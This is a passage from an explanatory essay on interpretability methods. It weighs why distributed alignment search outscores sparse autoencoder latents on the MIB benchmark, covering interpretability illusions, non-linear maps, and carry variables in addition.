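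The number of values a variable can take is a better guide to how many dimensions it needs. The average activations for $n$ values span at most $n - 1$ dimensions once we subtract their common mean. A carry that is either 0 or 1 therefore needs one dimension, the position of one of four options needs at most three, and six continents need at most five. A model could use more if it represents the same value differently in different prompts. Otherwise, a few latents could cover such a variable, and a mask could include all of them. The exponential bound doesn't apply here because a handful of points doesn't fill a patch of a sphere. It therefore can't explain the gap on position, the largest in the benchmark.

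Country is a better candidate than continent for a variable that needs several dimensions, because there are far more countries than continents. But DAS's lead is smaller on country than on continent in both models, which doesn't support this view, though DAS's low scores on country leave little room for a large lead.

Principal components provide another way to test whether sparse codes are the problem. If they are, principal components should beat latents. Each component is a single direction, like a latent, but nearly every activation has a nonzero value on all of them, so a mask can select a subspace without collecting dozens of rarely active units. On position in the science questions, principal components do beat latents, by an average of 10 points across layers in Gemma-2 and 17 in Llama-3.1. On the colour questions, they lead by 16 points in Gemma-2 and 9 in Llama-3.1 at the best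 layer, but averaged across layers they lead by one point in Gemma-2 and trail by five in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to compute good components. Most of these results fit the idea that position occupies a dense subspace, but principal components also avoid reconstruction error, which could produce the same advantage.

On cities, latents beat principal components by one to three points on all three attributes in both models. A sparse code therefore doesn't visibly reduce performance there, and the gap to DAS must come mostly from something latents and principal components share, such as directions that aren't aligned with the attributes.

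Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry-digit variable, or may represent it non-linearly. DAS can still handle a variable that lies on a curve inside a plane, because it can swap the whole plane. But if no flat subspace isolates the variable, both DAS and the SAE fail. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear methods improved substantially on the benchmark's baselines, so flat subspaces probably miss something. This limits DAS's scores but can't explain why it outperforms SAE latents.

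A direct test would run DAS on the position of the correct option with one, two and three dimensions instead of 16. If three dimensions were enough for most of DAS's lead over the latents, the number of dimensions the variable needs could hardly explain that lead.

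## The case that supervised methods fit more than the model contains

DAS can search every subspace of a given size for the one that scores best. With that much freedom, it may find a swap that produces the right answers through a computation the model never performs on its own. So far we have assumed that the subspace holds a variable the model uses, and asked why the SAE represents that variable badly. If that assumption is wrong, some of DAS's lead is not evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

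DAS could perform better because of its training signal, its free choice of directions, or effects that it creates. The training signal can't explain why DAS beats masked latents, because DBM minimizes the same kind of loss with the same labels. Free choice of directions is a fair advantage wherever the model stores a variable at an angle to the neurons, as the small "p and q" network does. The comparison would be misleading only if DAS created the effect, and a high IIA doesn't rule that out.

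### Counting the free parameters

Take a 100-dimensional subspace of Gemma-2 2B's activations, which have 2,304 entries. DAS trains 100 directions of 2,304 numbers each, or 230,400 numbers. But the swap depends only on the subspace, and many sets of directions span the same one. Choosing among those sets accounts for 100 × 100 of the numbers. In general, a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space has

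$$k(d-k)$$

free parameters, which here comes to 100 × 2,204 = 220,400. A mask over a small dictionary makes 16,384 on-off choices, and a mask over neurons makes 2,304.

These counts aren't strictly comparable, since a parameter can take any value and a switch has only two settings. Even so, freedom alone doesn't determine how the methods rank. Neurons beat latents in all twelve of MIB's comparisons, averaged over layers, with a seventh as many choices. DAS's lead over neurons doesn't grow with its number of parameters either. For Gemma-2:

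| Variable | DAS dimensions | Free parameters | Mean lead over neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colours | 16 | 36,608 | 14 |
| Continent | 288 | 580,608 | 9 |
| Country | 288 | 580,608 | 4 |
| Answer letter, colours | 1,152 | 1,327,104 | 11 |

Even the smallest of these subspaces has many parameters relative to the available data. On the colour questions, DAS fits 36,608 parameters to about 300 examples, so it could easily memorize them. Memorized answers wouldn't carry over to new prompts, but DAS scores 93 at its best layer on prompts it hasn't trained on. Those prompts have the same format as the training ones, so DAS could still score well by learning a shortcut that works across that format.

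### A free subspace with weaker labels

Like DAS, Concept DAS learns a free subspace through interchange interventions, but it replaces the exact labels with a target taken from the model itself. Training adjusts the subspace until the model's output probabilities after the swap resemble its probabilities on the source prompt. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) tested the method on MIB with Gemma-2.

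For the answer letter, that target is correct. If the right option in the source has the letter F, the swap should make the model answer F, which is also what the model answers on the source prompt. For the position, the target is often wrong. Suppose that the base has options A to D, while the source has options E to H and the second is correct. Swapping the position should produce B, the second letter in the base prompt. But on the source prompt the model answers F and gives B hardly any probability, so training has little reason to favour B. The scores, with the best layer in brackets, reflect this:

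| Variable | DAS | Concept DAS | Masked neurons | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colours | 95 (97) | 89 (95) | 84 (99) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, science | 88 (94) | 93 (97) | 82 (99) | 63 (100) |
| Position, colours | 77 (93) | 63 (77) | 63 (84) | 44 (77) |
| Position, science | 76 (88) | 42 (61) | 63 (80) | 43 (74) |

Concept DAS does worse on position in the science questions than even masked SAE latents, which average 54. It also often scores low on position in the colour questions, except when the base and source prompts use the same letters, so that the model's answer to the source prompt is also the answer the swap should produce. Bao concludes that concept DAS can steer a model's output but is not a way to locate its internal variables.

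A freely chosen subspace therefore helps little without labels that specify what the swap should do, and masks use those labels too. But the experiment doesn't show whether DAS creates effects. Concept DAS was never trained towards the right output for position, so its failure doesn't show that a method trained on that output would fail in a model without the variable.

### How a swap can create an effect

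Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the right output through parts of a network that normally have no influence on it. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third.

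The first neuron is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but nothing reads it. The second is dormant: changing it would change the output, but it is zero for every input. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the possible swaps include:

| Direction swapped | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
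| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The source and the base differ by 4 on the first neuron, and the swap adds half of this, 2, to each of the first two neurons. The second neuron now has the value 2, and its output weight is 2, so the output rises by 4. The swap gets a perfect score using two neurons that play no part in the network's normal computation.

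A mask over neurons can't do this. It copies each source value into the same neuron it came from, so patching the first two neurons leaves the second at zero and the output at 1. DAS would also get 1 if its subspace contained both neurons' directions in full. The effect requires a direction that reads from one neuron and writes to another, which a learned rotation can supply. An SAE latent also reads and writes along different directions, so a mask might select one with a similar effect, but SAE training doesn't optimize for such latents.

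Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers read that signal. An MLP layer, which processes each token separately, sits between them, and earlier work had found that it contributed little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activation that would make the model choose the wrong name. They then repeated the search in the residual stream, the running total that each component reads from and adds to.

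| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

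A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions affect nothing downstream. Removing the DAS direction's component in those dimensions eliminated more than two-thirds of the direction's effect. That component can't affect the output by itself, so it must have supplied the variation that the rest of the direction turned into an effect, as the first neuron did in the small network.

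The corresponding removal made much less difference in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation, and they argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion. This matters for MIB because its swaps on cities and multiple-choice questions take place in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction without DAS, from the attention heads that read the signal, and it changed 45.1% of predictions.

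In the table, swapping the source's whole activation changed 55% of predictions, while swapping only the single DAS direction changed 75%. This is still odd, because the two prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so the source's whole activation is what the model naturally computes when the order is reversed. Even a direction with independent support can apparently push the model further than the natural change in activation does.

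### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. A test that penalizes directions for having such a part can therefore reject good explanations.

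They illustrate this with the third neuron of the small network, which actually carries the input. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a part that the output weights ignore, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, swapping along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would count as illusory even though it is faithful.

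That result depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45. The swap formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of exactly 5. But the mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because its remainder points the same way. With a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, so the test can't distinguish the two cases and the example doesn't support either side. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

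Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the small network artificial. Rotating the network's hidden layer can put the mixed direction in the role of the faithful one, while the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. They point out that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components.

The two groups also disagree about how to read the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these prompts right. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can exaggerate tiny changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's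 preference falls by about 50%, but its behaviour is practically the same.

A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is weaker evidence because they trained each DAS direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and nothing shows that it would work for another fact.

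Wu and colleagues also report that DAS, using a single direction to represent the order of the names, reached about 70% IIA in the residual stream after layer 8, but 0% on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers and 3% on the combined activations of 16 earlier tokens. That last search covered 12,288 dimensions, so it should have scored higher if a free choice of direction were enough to create the effect.

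Researchers still disagree about whether a route that no ordinary input activates belongs to the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network that interpretability methods should be able to discover. That view is reasonable if we want to know what an edit can do. But if a benchmark is meant to measure whether a method finds the variable the model uses, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument, because a dormant route doesn't explain any of the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

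### Non-linear maps can fit almost anything

The theory behind DAS doesn't require a rotation, and a more flexible map could find variables that the model stores on a curve. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function is allowed, then under certain assumptions one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it and get a perfect IIA.

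The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that a swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. There are only countably many such combinations, but uncountably many activations lead to each output. We can therefore define the map so that it sends every new combination back to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the answers, and the network only has to output them.

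A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on the names task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size, although those models can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm, with lower accuracy, to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a non-linear map scored over 80% on a randomly initialized network.

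These maps had learned something specific to the names. When the training and test prompts used different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410M model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names exposed the false alignment in this case. MIB's private test set for the names task already uses names that don't appear in training.

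### What linear maps found

Standard DAS is linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Linear maps also behaved much better in the experiments. As the 410M model trained, their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

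A further experiment comes closer to measuring how much a linear map can find that isn't in the network, because it uses networks whose algorithm is known. The task is to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are each a statement that two vectors are equal. This always has the same value as "q and (p or r)", so a network could compute it either way. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested each network for both algorithms at the layer where they had implanted the variables.

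| Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| The one the network uses | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| The other, in the first network | About 75% | Near 100% |
| The other, in the second network | About 65% | Near 100% |

Half of the swaps should leave the output unchanged, so doing nothing would score 50%. The linear map correctly scores higher on the algorithm that the network uses, but it also scores 15 to 25 points above that baseline on the algorithm that the network doesn't use. Some of this excess is legitimate, because the two algorithms share parts and a swap that suits one will sometimes suit the other. Selecting individual neurons apparently gave a similar pattern. If so, a mask's score can also be inflated, and the inflation would partly cancel out when we compare masks with DAS.

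### Non-linear versions of DAS on MIB

The two non-linear entries in the BlackboxNLP shared task scored well above ordinary DAS on cities. One passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The other also has a small hidden layer before the tanh. Arad and colleagues give these scores for Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With hidden layer and tanh |
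|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position, colours | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Carry digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

On cities, the new methods lead DAS by 8 to 12 points on average, about as much as DAS leads masked latents. If DAS's lead proves that the SAE has missed a variable, then DAS must have missed a similar amount. Alternatively, the extra layers may supply some of the answers themselves.

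Greater expressivity doesn't explain these results very well, though. The version with a hidden layer can represent more functions, but it does no better on cities than the simpler one. The tanh version does no better on the carry digit either. A method that could fit anything should have gained most where DAS does badly.

Arad and colleagues also describe the added hidden layer as active only during training. If the swap at test time is an ordinary linear one, the gain must come from a better search, which found subspaces that standard DAS had missed. The researchers leave the question open, warning that the featurizer may have learned the causal variable itself and asking for more controls to check that the model contains the concept.

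### Activations that no input produces

An illusory swap works by producing an activation that the model would never compute. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that other swaps do this too. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Some swap will leave the natural range for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Masks over neurons have this problem as much as DAS does.

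In tests, three methods produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural samples differ from each other: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. The tests had different set-ups, so we can't use them to judge whether DAS is worse than an SAE in this respect.

Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless for many claims if it has no effect on later layers. It is more worrying if it activates a mechanism that natural inputs leave inactive. In one small network from the paper, adding the average difference between class A and class B to an example of B made the network answer A, as intended. An accuracy score would count this as a success, even though the score for A came entirely from a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural example of either class.

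Such a change can also have effects that don't appear on the test prompts. Grant and colleagues added a second input, representing context, to the same network. In some contexts the altered activation still gave A, but in others it gave a third class, C, which those contexts would not normally produce. Ruling this out would require testing every context, so a good score on one set of prompts isn't enough.

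Changing the continent of Paris to Asia while keeping its country as France produces a combination that no real city has, so some departure from real activations is unavoidable. This isn't true of the position of the correct option, since the second option is correct in many prompts with options A to D. Researchers could therefore compare the swapped activation with real ones that should carry the same information. DAS has its largest lead over the latents on this variable.

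Grant and colleagues turned this comparison into an additional training loss that penalizes the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations with the expected values. They added it to Boundless DAS in a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model, on a reasoning task from earlier work. With a small weight, the penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA, which indicates that much of the original departure was unnecessary for the score.

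In an artificial task, they trained DAS on a version of this loss alone, applied only to the causal subspace. IIA was as high as with the usual loss, above 99%, while a measure of the departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes held out of training. Across runs, subspaces with larger departures transferred less well. A large departure is therefore a useful warning sign, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the swap avoids hidden routes.

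### Which controls linear DAS has passed

Held-out data gives the clearest evidence that DAS's lead is real. In RAVEL, DAS outperformed SAE latents and masked neurons on both new entities and new prompt templates. Wu and colleagues report that Boundless DAS kept an IIA of around 85% in out-of-domain tests on Alpaca, a model based on Llama. Memorization therefore explains little of the lead, though an effect that DAS creates rather than finds in the model could still carry over to new prompts if it relies on something they all share.

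The results on random networks are less complete. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps do well only as the model learns the task, but they note that earlier studies sometimes got above-chance scores from random models. A random-network control would be difficult to run on MIB because the benchmark drops prompts that the model answers wrongly, which would leave hardly any.

Shuffled labels are a more practical control. Researchers could keep the trained model and train DAS on a false rule, such as one where a source whose correct answer is the second option should make the model choose the fourth. If DAS learned the false rule almost as well as the true one, its score on the true rule would mean little. Sutter and colleagues mention that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark for intervention methods on grammar, used a similar control for memorization. The MIB scores that Arad and colleagues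 reprint include no such baseline for DAS or the masks.

Nobody appears to have compared the methods at equal capacity either. In Gemma-2, DAS with seven dimensions has 16,079 free parameters, close to the 16,384 switches in a mask over a small dictionary. With one dimension it has 2,303, almost the same as the number of neurons. The single direction that changed 75% of GPT-2's predictions on the names task had only 767 free parameters, so DAS can have a large effect with a small subspace.

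On present evidence, created effects are a serious problem for non-linear maps and for swaps inside MLP layers. The case against linear DAS in the residual stream is much weaker. Created effects may add some points to its score, especially on cities, where even a perfect swap has to leave the natural range. But no evidence so far suggests that they could account for the whole 26-point lead over latents on position. Training DAS and the masks on shuffled position labels would show how much of that lead comes from created effects.

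## The case that benchmarks ask for variables the model does not use

In every MIB test, a researcher specifies the variable first. DAS then learns a subspace for that variable, while an SAE trained earlier on general text gets a low score if its latents don't isolate it. According to this explanation, the language model may divide the task into different variables. A dictionary that captured the model's own variables perfectly would still score badly, and its score would measure only how far those variables differ from the researcher's.

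### Known and unknown concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the general argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even the ones that seem shared to differ on close inspection. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this label encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. They would give the machine's concept a new name, as a reminder that nobody yet knows how it differs.

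Hewitt and colleagues' best example of a concept that only a machine had comes from chess, where researchers extracted new strategic concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero learned by playing games and became stronger than any human, whereas language models learn about continents from human writing, so their concept of a continent is less likely to be alien. Mueller and colleagues cite Hewitt and colleagues' paper for the point that a model's concepts may not match the ones people use on the same task, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens for variables like those in MIB.

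Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. SAEs have done badly on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In discovery tasks, the concept is the result. For instance, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, picked the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

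An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in an interchange intervention, where every case it misses lowers the score. Once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement.

MIB tests known concepts, so this is a good reason not to judge SAEs by MIB alone. But it doesn't explain their low scores, because a variable can be known to the researcher and also used by the model. Peng and colleagues themselves attribute the poor detection results to information lost in reconstruction. To attribute the gap between SAEs and DAS to a mismatch of concepts, one has to show that the model doesn't use the variable the benchmark tests. The best candidate for such a variable is the carry in addition.

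### Carrying the one

To add 17 and 75 by the school method, we add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2 and carry the 1. The tens digits and the carry then add up to 9, so the answer is 92. MIB's causal model works the same way. Its carry variable is 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the carry from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25" should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32.

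No method does this well. The scores, with the best layer in brackets, are:

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE latents | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as being at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that the results differ because Llama-3.1 encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 uses one token per digit.

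Even the faint signs are probably misleading. Half of the source prompts are random additions, and in the other half the carry always differs from the base's while much else stays the same. With 17 + 75 as the base, the source might be 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base should turn 92 into 82, but 82 is also the correct answer to the source, so a swap that copies the tens digit of the source's answer would pass.

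Mueller and colleagues think this is what DAS found in Llama-3.1. It seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers when they used matched sources, but failed completely when they used random ones. The best-layer score of 65 could, for example, be the average of 100% on the matched sources and 30% on the random ones. Making no intervention would score about 50% on the random ones, since the carry is the same in about half of those pairs.

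DAS beat the SAE latents by an average of 16 points in Llama-3.1, probably because it was better at exploiting a digit correlated with the carry, not because it found a carry variable. Its lead is therefore not evidence that the SAE missed such a variable, and the complaint about benchmarks is justified in this case.

### Adding without a carry

A model can add correctly without representing a carry. Suppose it places numbers around a circle by their last digit, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. To add 36 and 59, it adds their angles, 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5. Suppose also that a second, rougher computation estimates that the sum is between 88 and 97. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95. Neither computation records a carry, even though the units digits add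 up to 15.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line for overall size. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE to study how a language model computes 36 + 59. According to Peng and colleagues, one active unit represented a final digit of 5, another represented problems of roughly 40 plus 50, and together they produced 95.

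*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) gives a less orderly account, in which models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. It isn't yet clear how these accounts fit together in any one model.

The 36 + 59 result is the best support for using sparse dictionaries to discover variables. A researcher who started from the addition method taught in school would have tested for a carry and probably not for "roughly 40 plus 50". The result also suggests that a fairer addition benchmark would use the last digit and the rough size of the sum as causal variables. MIB reports scores only for the carry, so it is unknown whether SAE latents would come closer to DAS on those two variables.

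### A stricter search for the carry

MIB's arithmetic test covers two models and two-digit numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives results for four-digit addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The study used pairs of problems in which the carry into one column differed. Swapping the carry should have changed only the answer digit in that column.

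Boundless DAS had 1,024 training pairs and another 256 for choosing among four layers, two token positions and three random seeds. Even so, only 1.6% of held-out swaps worked in the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and only 12.5% worked in the final checkpoint, which also had reinforcement learning. Replacing the whole activations of eight consecutive tokens never produced the predicted answer.

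Linear probes at the last token of the prompt could still identify the carry into a column in 71% to 74% of cases, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But moving an activation along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than moving it the same distance in random directions. The probe may have detected the digits themselves, since large digits usually produce a carry.

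The study lists other possible reasons for the failure. The model might spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or represent it non-linearly. The researchers might also have searched in the wrong places.

The model does seem to use carries that it has written down. The researchers let it reason step by step, then blocked its attention to the two steps where it worked out a carry and applied it. In the final checkpoint, this changed the relevant digit more often than blocking two random steps did. It also disrupted other digits, so the effect isn't specific to the carry. Still, the model may rely on a carry in its own text even if no single activation contains a carry that a researcher can swap.

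### Whether an SAE lists the model's own variables

Even if the researcher's variables can be wrong, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* against treating the SAE's latents as the right ones. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths, mainly eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

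To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into it. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing something. Latents that closely resembled existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same content twice.

Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, suggesting they were combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein, for example, combined directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Widening a dictionary therefore adds missing content but also produces more latents that aren't atomic. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

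A network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE trained on it might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active latent instead of two. The larger dictionary has no latent for blue, although the network represents blue. So we can't conclude that a model doesn't use a variable just because an SAE has no latent for it.

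The set of latents isn't unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of another and counted a feature as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions were similar. SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others.

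Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable, so each training run misses meaningful features that another finds. Latents matched more often across runs in SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs. Two dictionaries with different latents could span similar subspaces, in which case a mask that selects many latents might work about equally well with either. But two dictionaries that differ this much can't both be the correct list of the model's variables.

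Peng and colleagues' argument is compatible with these results, because discovery requires only useful candidates that researchers then check, not a canonical list. But the results undermine the claim that a low IIA means the SAE reflects the model's variables and the researcher's hypothesis doesn't, because an SAE's latents depend on its width and random seed, while the language model's variables stay the same.

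### Causal models that fit only some inputs

A causal model can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and a single IIA score hides the difference. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out where it fits:

1. Keep only the inputs that the language model answers correctly.
2. Choose a candidate location for the variable, using DAS or a swap of the full activation.
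3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.
4. Search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In one test, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement, then looks up the name there. Only 24% of all pairs were linked. The questions that fit the hypothesis were mostly about the first three statements or the last one, and most questions about the six in between did not fit. The model seems to rely on position near the ends of the list and on something else in the middle.

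SAE latents complemented the human variable in this diagnosis by helping to show where it stops working. When a classifier used the latents to pick new inputs that should fit the hypothesis, swaps among those inputs succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a simple rule based on the statement's position.

A second test shows how a wrong variable can score fairly well. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r", and DAS found an early location for the final output with an IIA of about 78%. The location actually held r. The swaps worked mainly on the roughly three-quarters of inputs where "p and q" is false, because the output equals r on those inputs. The carry result in Llama-3.1 is probably similar, with the tens digit in place of r.

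For the language of a city, a subspace from multi-task DAS reached a held-out IIA of only 14.3% in Llama-3.1 8B. IIA was about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an edit with no effect would score as well. The high score therefore doesn't show that the variable works for English and Spanish. Swaps between different languages, which are the real test, mostly failed.

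DAS averages 63 on MIB for the same attribute in the same model, on prompts where not intervening scores about 50. The two tests use different swaps, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a middling MIB score doesn't establish that the model has a general language variable.

### Which variables the models do use

The explanation fails for variables on which DAS reaches a high IIA on held-out prompts, since something in the model acts like the researcher's variable unless the swap itself creates the effect. The clearest case is the position of the correct option, because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on DAS.

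In Qwen-2.5, replacing the full activation scores 99% for position at the best layer on the colour questions. This swap involves no training, so the score can't come from learning to produce the right answers. Copying the source's answer can't explain a score that high either. MIB averages over sources that change the position of the correct option, the letters of the options, or both. Copying the source's answer works reliably only when just the position changes, and leaving the base's answer unchanged works only when just the letters change. To succeed on all three kinds of source, the activation has to carry the position without the letter.

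Gemma-2 doesn't separate the two as neatly, and its full-vector score peaks at 77. But DAS reaches 93 on Gemma-2, and the places where it succeeds fit the causal model. In the middle layers it finds the position at the token for the correct option's letter, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The failure in the middle of a list of ten statements doesn't seem to occur with four options, since DAS could hardly score 93 if swaps usually failed for the second and third.

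The variables in MIB then divide roughly as follows, with DAS's best-layer scores for Gemma-2 before the slash and Llama-3.1 after it:

| Variable | DAS | Does the model appear to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colours | 97 / 100 | Yes, since it has to output the letter |
| Position, colours | 93 / 91 | Yes |
| Position, science | 88 / 84 | Yes |
| Continent | 85 / 83 | Mostly |
| Language | 70 / 70 | Only partly, if at all |
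| Country | 67 / 64 | Only partly, if at all |
| Carry digit | 35 / 65 | No good evidence that it does |

The conclusion about country applies to these models but not to every model. In GPT-2 Small, DAS separated country from continent almost perfectly, though only for 40 cities with short names.

A mismatch between the benchmarks' variables and the model's own is a good explanation for the carry results and may explain part of the low scores on country and language. But DAS also does badly on those variables, and its largest leads over SAE latents are on position, which the models do appear to use. If SAEs reliably revealed a model's own variables, they should have revealed position.

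The explanation also doesn't account for why masked neurons clearly beat SAE latents on position, with the same prompts and labels. If the model lacked the variable MIB tests for, every method should do poorly, and neurons should have no advantage, since they aren't especially aligned with human concepts.

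## Is the variable missing from the dictionary, or are the wrong latents selected?

If a dictionary contains good latents for a variable but researchers pick the wrong ones, the training objective did not cause the low score, and a better search would raise it without retraining. Better selection has considerably raised SAE scores on a looser test, in which researchers steer a model's free text towards a concept. Poor selection probably explains less of the gap in MIB, where researchers already use a mask to select latents by the effect of swapping them, with the same labels as DAS.

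### Three ways for a swap to fail

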